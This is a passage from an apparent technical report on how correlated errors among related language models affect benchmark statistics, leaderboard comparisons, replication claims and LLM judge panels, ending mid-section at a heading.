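Takayama and Shimizu report a real case where a model family stands out. They combined results from 6,544 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. For most entries, they used a fractional response, the probability the model assigned to the correct option, instead of a 0 or 1. They warn that 6,544 entries does not mean 6,544 independently developed families.

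Takayama and Shimizu plotted each model's estimated ability against its average probability on the correct option for the 193 questions on high school government and politics. The points formed several curved bands instead of one, and models derived from Mistral made up most of one band. So models from different families could have the same average but different estimated abilities. When they weighted the averages by discrimination, the two main bands nearly merged.

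The merging follows from the two-parameter model's equation, which ties ability to the weighted score, and Takayama and Shimizu caution that it isn't evidence that the family differences have disappeared. Mistral's derivatives put their probability on a different mix of questions from other models with the same average, and the discriminations determine how much that mix adds to the weighted score. Across all subjects, 3,697 of the 14,042 questions got a discrimination of zero and so had no influence on any model's estimated ability. The analysis doesn't show whether Mistral's derivatives themselves shaped the discriminations. Finding out would require refitting the items without those models.

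#### Short and adaptive tests

Analysts often use the fitted item parameters to choose a small set of items for testing new models. An adaptive test goes further and picks each item according to the model's earlier answers. Both methods favor items with high Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the ability:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so errors in discrimination matter more when items are selected by information than in a full test. An item whose estimated discrimination has risen from 1 to 1.66 appears 2.8 times as informative at its own difficulty. Selection will tend to pick the items with the most inflated estimates, including those that separate one large model family from the other models, so the new model is tested largely on such items.

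Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the items for Fluid Benchmarking, their adaptive method, on 102 models, excluding the six models they meant to test and their relatives. This keeps a tested model's own family from affecting how its test is calibrated, but it doesn't make the 102 calibration models independent of each other.

The method still worked well in practice. With 10 items per benchmark, a model's estimated rank on one benchmark predicted its accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same capability with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier way of choosing 10 items. A short test can therefore be useful even when its item parameters are imperfect. However, the comparison used saved versions of only six models, taken at different stages of training, so it provides little evidence about whether the method ranks unrelated finished models fairly.

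### A second ability, or a few similar models?

If a group of models shares a pattern of right and wrong answers, an analyst may conclude that the benchmark measures more than one ability. Ali examined this with 24 models from ten families and 500 MMLU questions.

The test uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the questions. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the answers follows one pattern of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Overall ability produces one large eigenvalue, because stronger models tend to do better on all the questions. A large second eigenvalue suggests that something beyond ability affects the answers, but data with a single ability also produce a fairly large one, because right/wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than answers to questions of different difficulty. Ali therefore fitted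 one-ability IRT models, simulated new data from them, and checked whether the real eigenvalues exceeded the simulated ones.

With the answer options in their original order, the second eigenvalue was 49.9, above the 99th percentile of the simulations from three one-ability models that allow for guessing. This apparent second ability was the letter preference described earlier. When Ali rotated the options so that each correct answer appeared once under each letter, the pattern followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Most of the pattern came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies. Removing it lowered the eigenvalue to 35.0, within the range of the simulations from a one-ability model with random guessing, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4.

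Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four rotations. A model that guesses by letter has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing so. The second eigenvalue was now unremarkable, but a joint test of the second, third and fourth still showed a marginal excess. Before running this test, Ali had listed four groups of sibling models, nine models in total, such as Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how the result depends on which models are kept.

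| Models removed | p-value against a two-parameter model | p-value against a Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| All but one from each sibling group (24 ways) | 0.09 to 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.69 |
| Five from outside the groups, at random (24 draws) | At most 0.047 | At most 0.046 |
| One of the Phi pair and one of the Llama pair (4 ways) | 0.22 to 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B only | 0.059 | 0.089 |

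Keeping one model per sibling group ended the rejection every time, while removing the same number of other models never did. This fits the idea that near-duplicate models can look like an extra ability. After Ali subtracted the two-parameter model's predictions, the Phi and Llama pairs also had the two highest correlations among all 276 pairs, 0.40 and 0.27.

The evidence is still weak. The 24 ways of removing siblings overlap so much that they amount to one comparison. The rejection also disappears if only Llama-3.2-1B is removed, or if the 217 questions on which some model gave an unreadable reply are dropped. The test rejects slightly too often, and correcting for this puts the p-values for the full set between 0.017 and 0.057. Ali also found that the test would miss a second ability half as strong as the first about four times in five, so the lack of a clear excess doesn't establish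 that MMLU measures only one ability.

A shared name does not reliably predict dependence either. After the same subtraction, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B correlated at only 0.03. In a set like Ali's, related models also reduce precision only slightly. If the Phi and Llama pairs were the only dependent ones, the 24 models would provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. A public leaderboard with hundreds of fine-tunes of a few popular base models could lose far more precision.

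### Small and uneven sets of models

Some IRT estimates would be unreliable even if all the models were unrelated. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference, and a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* introduced for language models.

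Human exams typically have many more test-takers than questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many more questions than models. Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become too slow or demanding for large benchmarks. Methods that scale better can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few models or abilities aren't normally distributed.

Jiang and colleagues' simulations include clustered abilities, but models with similar abilities can still err independently on each item. The simulated answers came from IRT models, so both independence assumptions held, and the problems they found are in addition to those that sibling models cause. A leaderboard dominated by a few families may well have both kinds of problem, since a family's members often have similar abilities as well as shared errors. The guarantee about rankings in the Rasch model doesn't necessarily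 help here, because it applies to exact maximum-likelihood estimates and a faster approximation may not preserve it.

### Ability, scale or common origin?

Related models also make it harder to settle what benchmarks measure as a group. Factor analysis explains the correlations between test scores by a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors. When researchers apply it to language models, they often find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Such a factor could reflect a general ability, the size of the models, or the common origin of many of them.

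The case for ability is that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on quite different ones, and that this pattern can be used to make predictions. Ruan and colleagues (2024) analyzed 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. The first principal component, the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation, accounted for about 80% of the variation. Together with two smaller components, it helped predict performance on other, more complex tasks.

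How much one factor dominates depends on the tests, however. On Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation in abilities, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so no single "safety" ability could summarize the results. *Messier* (2026), which compares benchmarks for AI agents, found a common signal along with substantial variation specific to each benchmark.

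Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. When the analysis included model size and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and scores, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was illusory.

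Kearns's own results don't support such a strong conclusion. The alternative analysis both allowed for the curve and adjusted for model size. When Kearns allowed for the curve but left out size, the largest factors had 41% and 37%, so allowing for the curve was enough to break up the dominant factor. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size also predicted scores less accurately than the factors did. When Kearns held out each task in turn and predicted its top fifth of scores from the rest, the average squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.16 using factors that took account of size.

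If larger models are better at most tasks because they are larger, then scale is a cause of general ability, and we should expect the two to correlate. They are therefore not rival explanations in the way Kearns suggests. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is observational and can't establish causes.

The third explanation is that a few large model families produce much of the pattern. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 fine-tunes of each of two base models, and one base is better on all ten benchmarks by two within-family standard deviations. Suppose also that scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated within each family. Across all 200 models, every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.5, and the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variation. The better base may well be more able, but the 200 rows contain only one comparison between independent base models, so they are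 very weak evidence that benchmark scores are positively correlated across models in general.

Kearns didn't remove related models from the set of 4,395, so their common origin could have inflated the general factor. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns reviews, is the best evidence that common origin isn't the whole explanation. They cut 3,862 leaderboard models to 591 by removing redundant ones and still found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. Model size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor. Removing near-duplicates doesn't remove every shared base model or teacher, so their result weakens the common-origin explanation but doesn't rule it out. Text that all the models learned from can't explain the factor by itself, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models.

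Most likely, a general tendency to perform well exists and partly results from scale, but published percentages of variance are a poor measure of its strength because they depend too much on which models people happened to upload. A better estimate would need many separately trained base models, with several at each size.

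## Does dependence make leaderboards and comparisons less reliable?

When two models answer the same items, a positive correlation between their errors makes the difference between their scores more precise but their average score less precise. A leaderboard can therefore rank related models well and still be weak evidence about models in general.

### Differences and averages

Suppose two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ over a large population of possible items, and both answer n items drawn at random from it. On one item, the variances of their 0/1 scores are v₁ = a₁(1 − a₁) and v₂ = a₂(1 − a₂), and the covariance is φ√(v₁v₂), since right answers correlate exactly as strongly as errors do. The covariance is subtracted in the variance of a difference and added in the variance of a sum, so over n items

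Var(difference) = (v₁ + v₂ − 2φ√(v₁v₂)) / n

Var(average) = (v₁ + v₂ + 2φ√(v₁v₂)) / (4n).

The table applies these formulas to models with accuracies of 80% and 78% on 1,000 items. The last column gives the number of items needed for an observed two-point gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| φ | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the average | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
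| 0 | 1.82 points | 0.91 points | 3,200 |
| 0.3 | 1.52 points | 1.04 points | 2,200 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 points | 1.15 points | 1,300 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 points | 1.25 points | 300 |

If the sample includes many hard items, both models' scores fall. This shared effect cancels out of the difference between the scores but remains in their average. The effect on averages grows with the number of models. For ten models with 80% accuracy, the standard error of their average score is 0.4 points if their errors are independent and 1.0 points if every pair has a φ of 0.6.

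### Paired comparison

An evaluator can get the more precise difference without calculating φ. In a paired analysis, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item, which gives −1, 0 or 1. The average of these differences is the gap between the models, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error of that gap. The differences already reflect any correlation between the models, whatever caused it. The models therefore don't have to be independent of each other, as long as the items are independent draws.

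For right/wrong scores, a common version is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models. It ignores the items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If b items are right only for one model and c only for the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and the gap is significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84. In the example with φ = 0.6, both models miss 143 items, only the weaker one misses 77, and only the stronger one misses 57. The statistic is 19²/134 = 2.7, so 1,000 items are not quite enough. If the errors were independent, the same gap would come from 176 and 156 items, and the statistic would be only 1.1.

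Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis for language models, which makes comparisons more precise without further testing. In Miller's framework, a model's score on an item is its expected score there plus random variation between answers. The random parts are unrelated across models, so the gain in precision comes from the same items being easy or hard for different models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on popular benchmarks. If a leaderboard publishes only total scores, its readers can't use this gain, so Miller also recommends publishing pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

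Dependence between items makes comparisons less reliable. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several of its questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error formulas also rely on a normal approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation is unsuitable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

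#### What pairing gains in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By the formula above, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.5.

Much of the remaining error comes from models giving different answers when asked the same question again. Averaging several answers per question reduces this error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

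Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many items a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. Across 40 comparisons of five open-weight models, pairing reduced this number by a median factor of 2.15. Eleven comparisons still had too few items, including all seven with gaps of two points or less.

Kotawala also examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. The third and fourth models were 0.10 points apart with a φ of 0.99, and the sixth and seventh were 0.08 points apart with a φ of 0.49. If results on questions from the same subject are allowed to be correlated, confirming the first gap would take about 41,000 items and confirming the second would take more than 10 million. Most of this difference comes from φ. A φ of 0.99 suggests that the third and fourth models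 are near-copies, so their order is much easier to establish, though it matters little which is ahead.

This leaderboard had too few items to detect four of the nine gaps between neighboring models. Treating the 14 subjects as groups of related questions raised that number to six. For instance, the fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent items would have been enough to detect that gap. But most of the gap came from particular subjects, so the number of items needed rose to 13,621. This adjustment is appropriate for an evaluator who wants to know which model would do better on new subjects, but unnecessary for one interested only in these 14.

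#### Many comparisons at once

Readers can compare every pair of models on a leaderboard, and some gaps will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models with correlated scores. At least one of the six pairwise tests gave a false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

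The lower false-alarm rate would be about the same without the correlation of 0.5 between the models, although Mandujano Reyes links it to that correlation. If every pair of models is equally correlated, the variation they share cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The tests are related because comparisons such as first against second and first against third share a model. Equal correlation therefore makes each comparison more precise but leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, so evaluators still have to correct for the number of tests. Among six real models with similar scores on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 paired comparisons looked significant before correction, and three remained significant after it.

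### Reusing one test set

Developers often test many models on the same benchmark and keep the ones that score well. Some of these will score well because they happen to suit the particular items, which is a form of overfitting to the test set. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that similarity between models limits this problem.

One study compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.59.

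Suppose a researcher wants 95% confidence that every model's score is within one point of its true accuracy. The standard method estimates the risk of a larger error by adding up each model's separate probability of one. This sum overstates the risk when models are similar, because their scores tend to be far off together: a test set that is too easy for one is too easy for the others. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the researcher could test 257,397 models according to the standard method, and about four times as many according to Mania and colleagues' calculation, which accounts for similarity.

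They also calculated that the limit would be 100 million models if every image were either easy for all models or hard, with independent errors on the hard ones, as in the first example of models A and B. To match the ImageNet figures, about 65% of images would have to be easy, but all 66 models were right on only 27.8% of images and all were wrong on 4.7%. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, but they think the true limit is probably even higher.

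Similarity between models may also help rankings carry over to new test sets. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) found that for any two of the 66 models, the less accurate one was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. They proved that if the less accurate model is never right where the more accurate one is wrong, and the new test set isn't too different from the old one, accuracies on the new set are close to a linear function of accuracies on the old set.

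Independent errors would allow much larger changes. In one of their examples, three models with independent errors score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test. On a test set that differs from it about as much as a newly collected ImageNet set does from the original ImageNet set, they could score 65%, 57% and 83%, so the middle model would come last.

Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for language models, similar to the ImageNet figure, so the argument about reuse should apply to them too. But it covers only developers who learn about the test set from scores, not cases where test items leak. Many language benchmarks are also much smaller than ImageNet. With 1,000 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error of a single model's score is 1.3 points, so no method could guarantee that the score is accurate to within one point.

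### The inflated best score

The top score on a leaderboard usually overstates how good the top model is, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with classifiers that guess the results of 20 fair coin flips. A single classifier has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

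Møllersen and Holsbø use a common-factor model to study dependent classifiers. Each item has a hidden variable Y₀ that is either 0 or 1. Every classifier's success on the item has the same correlation ρ₀ with Y₀, and the classifiers are independent once Y₀ is known. Any two classifiers then have a correlation of φ = ρ₀². They suggest that Y₀ could represent the influence of a common training sample, but it could equally represent the item's difficulty.

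They simulated 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 3,000 items. The first two rows of the table are their results, and the third is an estimate from a normal approximation to the same model.

| φ | Expected best score | Standard deviation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 0.18 points |
| 0.36 | 91.4% | 0.35 points |
| 0.59 | about 91.1% | about 0.44 points |

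Correlation reduces the inflation to roughly √(1 − φ) times its value under independence, because shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together and can't put one classifier ahead of another. But this shared luck also makes the top score less predictable. When Møllersen and Holsbø fixed the number of items with Y₀ = 1, the standard deviation for φ = 0.36 fell from 0.35 to 0.15 points.

The simulation uses a correlation of 0.36 to match the ImageNet models' similarity of 0.85, but under the paper's own formula, a similarity of 0.85 implies a correlation of 0.59. The simulation therefore understates how much the models' correlation reduces the inflation.

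Correlation also makes a better new classifier more likely to match the expected best score of its competitors. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.1%, competing against 1,000 independent classifiers with 90%. The new classifier has only a 10% chance of matching their expected best score. By the same normal approximation, the chance would be about 21% if all the classifiers, including the new one, were correlated at 0.36.

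The same reasoning applies to a developer who enters ten equally good versions of one model and advertises the best result. With 80% accuracy and 1,000 items, the best of the ten scores would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.9 points on average if the versions' errors were independent. If the versions are siblings whose errors correlate at a φ of 0.9, the average excess is about 0.6 points.

### Replication on related models

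The comparisons so far concern particular models. A researcher who tries a new prompting method on ten models usually wants to know whether it also works on untested models. The ten models are a sample from a larger population, and ten closely related models represent that population poorly.

Suppose the method's true effect on accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points between families and 1 point between models in a family. Suppose also that testing one model on 1,000 items measures its effect with a standard error of 1 point, and that these measurement errors are independent between models. For ten siblings, the variance of the average effect, as an estimate for models in general, is

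3² + 1²/10 + 1²/10.

Only the second and third terms are divided by ten, because the siblings share one family effect. For ten unrelated models, all three terms are divided by ten. The table compares the actual standard error with the one an analyst would calculate from the spread of the ten results.

| Models tested | Items per model | Reported standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
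| Ten siblings | 1,000 | 0.45 points | 3.03 points |
| Ten siblings | 100,000 | 0.32 points | 3.02 points |
| Ten unrelated models | 1,000 | 1.05 points | 1.05 points |
| Ten unrelated models | 100,000 | 1.00 points | 1.00 points |

An average gain of two points on the siblings would look highly significant, at more than four reported standard errors from zero, but as evidence about models in general it is less than one standard error from zero. Testing on 100 times as many items shrinks the reported standard error but leaves the actual one almost unchanged, because extra items provide no information about other model families.

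The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert used the term pseudo-replication for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the idea to model evaluation. Miller makes a similar point, warning against treating several answers to one question as answers to separate questions. Adding questions likewise doesn't increase the number of models tested.

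The formula for the effective number of models applies here if we replace φ with the correlation between siblings' effects. In the example, that correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so ten siblings count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent models. An evaluator can't infer this correlation from φ, because two siblings may miss mostly the same questions and still respond differently to a new prompt.

More items do reduce the error that comes from the choice of items. If all ten models take the same 1,000 items, and those items happen to suit the new method, the gain will appear on every model, whether or not the models are related.

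Mandujano Reyes's six models show how easy it is to count results from related models as separate evidence. Three of the models are Mistral, two are Yi and one is Qwen. Both Mistral models tuned to follow instructions scored below the untuned Mistral model, by 1.3 and 5.3 points. Someone who looked only at these three could report that instruction tuning lowers scores and that the result had been replicated. But the tuned Yi model scored 1.8 points higher than the untuned one. The 1.3-point and 1.8-point differences could be chance, so the data don't establish that the families respond differently. The two Mistral comparisons also provide much less than two independent confirmations, since both use the same untuned model.

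Claims about training methods have the same problem, even in a comparison of only two models. Wang compared models trained in the same way with different random seeds. On one question-answering benchmark, statistically significant differences between their scores were more common than chance would predict. A paired test can therefore correctly show that one model is better than another even when the methods that produced them are equally good. To show that a method is better, researchers need several separate training runs with each method.

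Even when models are unrelated, testing too few of them makes false alarms more common. *GYROval* treats each model as a cluster of answers and cites a common recommendation of about 50 clusters for the usual corrected standard errors. It reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. If the models belong to a few families and the claim is about models in general, the relevant number of clusters is the number of families, which is even smaller.

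Replicating a result on several fine-tunes of one base model still helps support narrower claims. If the result holds for ten of them, it is unlikely to be an accident of a single fine-tuning run, and they are the right sample for a claim about models derived from that base. Even ten models from ten developers may have learned from much the same web text. Their agreement is good evidence about models trained on such text, but weaker evidence about models trained on anything else.

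## What happens when models vote or grade each other?

If models share errors, a majority vote is less accurate than it would be if their errors were independent, and agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right. Methods that infer accuracy from agreement can rank two near-copies of a mediocre model above a better one. Panels still tend to beat their average member, though often not their best.

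### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options and that each voter is right with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 73% of the time with nine voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

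Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent so that the law of large numbers applies. If each voter is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the share of right votes approaches p as independent voters are added, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right. If all the voters copy one of them, the votes are either all right or all wrong, and the majority is right with probability p however many voters there are.

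The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version that requires independence only once the facts that influence several voters, such as shared evidence, are held fixed. But this version also requires every voter to be right more than half the time whatever those facts are, and voters who all see misleading evidence will mostly be wrong. Holding more facts fixed makes independence more plausible but this kind of competence less so. A third version assumes only that, for any given margin, voters' competence is at least as likely to be above one half by that margin as below it. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the facts favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

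For models, the shared evidence can be a training corpus they have in common. In the earlier example, where the corpus lacked the facts for a fifth of the items, a panel of unlimited size was right on only 80% of the items.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Evaluators often use a panel because they have no answer key, so they don't know which judges deserve more weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the judges' accuracy and the right answers together. It assumes that judges err independently given the true label. For yes/no questions, each judge has two unknown rates, one for how often it says "yes" when "yes" is right and one for how often it says "no" when "no" is right. The usual procedure is:

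1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at its label.
2. Estimate each judge's two rates by comparing its answers with the guessed labels.
3. Use those rates to calculate how probable each label is on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, a judge with accuracy p on both labels gets a weight proportional to log(p/(1−p)), so one judge with 80% accuracy outweighs three with 60%. If judges choose among K grades instead of two answers, each has K(K−1) unknown probabilities, as *AGORA* (2026) sets out for language models that rate quality. Parisi and colleagues point out that the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best, especially if the majority vote is a poor first guess.

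Their own method avoids the repeated guessing. Write each answer as +1 or −1, and let πᵢ be judge i's balanced accuracy, the average of its two rates. If errors are independent given the label, the covariance between two judges' answers is

qᵢⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²),

where b is the difference between the shares of items with the two labels. The covariances are then products of one number per judge, up to a common factor. Parisi and colleagues recover these numbers, up to scale, from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the covariances. They use them to rank the judges and to weight their votes.

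#### Two near-copies and a better model

An example with three models shows how this goes wrong. The two labels are equally common, so b = 0, and each model is as accurate on one label as on the other. A and B are near-copies. Each is right on 70% of items, and they give the same answer on 96%. C is right on 80% of items and errs independently of A and B.

The covariance between A and B is the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, or 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The covariance of C with either of them is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With three judges, the formula above can be solved for each one's accuracy:

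(2π_A − 1)² = q_AB·q_AC / q_BC = 0.92

(2π_C − 1)² = q_AC·q_BC / q_AB = 0.063

| Model | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 98% |
| B | 70% | 98% |
| C | 80% | 63% |

Two independent judges could agree on 96% of items only if both were nearly always right (or nearly always wrong), so the method rates A and B as excellent. It rates C as poor because C often disagrees with them. These estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every pattern of answers, so they are the best fit for Dawid and Skene's model, and checking the fit would not reveal a problem.

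The combined verdict follows A and B whenever they agree, and it is right on 71% of items, fewer than C gets right alone. When A and B agree and C disagrees, the fitted model gives A and B's answer a probability of more than 99.9%, but that answer is right only 38% of the time.

The same calculation can also overestimate the accuracy of unrelated models. For three models like the first pair in this report, whose errors are independent given the item but not given the label, it gives an accuracy of 86% instead of 80%, because varying difficulty makes them agree more often.

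#### A minority of copies

Parisi and colleagues also studied a "cartel", a group of classifiers that all predict some target other than the truth. When the target is unrelated to the truth and the cartel is small enough, their method learns to ignore it. In simulations with 100 classifiers, the method was still nearly perfect with a cartel of 20, while majority voting did much worse.

The number of members a cartel needs to take over depends on how closely they follow their target. According to the paper's theorem, the method follows whichever group has the larger sum of (2 × accuracy − 1)², where a cartel member's accuracy is measured against the cartel's target. If honest classifiers are 70% accurate and cartel members match their target 95% of the time, 17 members out of 100 are enough. Language models that share a misconception may well be the majority of a panel, and a method that uses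 only the panel's answers can't identify the honest side.

Simpler measures of confidence have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the entropy of a panel's votes, a measure of how divided they are, is zero whether all the judges are right or all give the same wrong verdict. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models check true and false claims, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

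### Nine judges on 1,000 items

Kohli measured how far a real panel falls short of independence. The nine judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In the first two, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. The correct answer for each item was the most common of 100 human labels. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers and were scored against the benchmark's own answer key.

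Kohli predicted how accurate the panel would be if its judges voted independently given the right label and the item's difficulty band. He did this by simulating judges with the same error patterns as the real ones.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy predicted under independence | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
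| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed φ, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

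The best judge's lead is partly luck. If the nine judges were equally good, picking the highest scorer would still add about 1.5 points on SNLI by chance. The actual lead was 6.5 points, so most of it is probably real.

#### Is the gap just difficulty?

Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy on MNLI with three difficulty bands, or 13.5% with ten. Both estimates are based on how difficult the items are for people, not for models.

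A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters. Each item has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), and the judges err independently given the item. The average difficulty equals the judges' average error rate, 32.5%, and the spread is set so that φ is 0.391. These two values leave no free parameters. The panel counts as right when at least five judges are right.

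| MNLI, 1,000 items | Predicted from difficulty alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 288 | 290 |
| All nine judges wrong | 47 | 51 |
| Majority vote right | 71% | 72% |

Difficulty can therefore account for nearly all of the gap if it means difficulty for these models, which includes any misconceptions they share. Kohli's result supports the narrower conclusion that broad bands of human disagreement don't explain the gap.

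Models share many errors even on items that people find clear. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30. But of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement, and only five were in the third with the least. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of even half the annotators, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

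#### The comparison with people

Kohli estimates that human panels contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the model panels. The 5.8 is for MNLI and corresponds to a φ of about 0.08. However, Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pooled human answers, which makes the simulated annotators independent given the item by construction.

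The answer key also favors people, because it is the most common human label. If most people share a misconception, the key marks it as correct, so their shared error isn't counted, whereas a misconception shared by most models is counted against all of them. The comparison therefore shows that models deviate from the human consensus together, but not that their errors about the truth are more correlated than people's.

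#### Reweighting the judges

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority: Dawid and Skene's method, weighting judges by their accuracy, and choosing weights from the correlations between judges' errors. The last two used the answer key to set the weights, and Kohli tested them on items not used for that purpose.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
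| Dawid and Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods never closed more than 11% of the gap. Correlation weights closed 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. The judges' accuracies were too similar for accuracy weights to change many verdicts, and fixed weights can't identify the items on which a minority is right.

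At least one of the nine judges was right on 94.9% of the MNLI items, so a perfect rule for choosing which judge to trust would have matched the accuracy predicted under independence. This doesn't show that such a rule exists, because nine random guesses among three labels would include the right one 97.4% of the time.

#### More judges, or different ones

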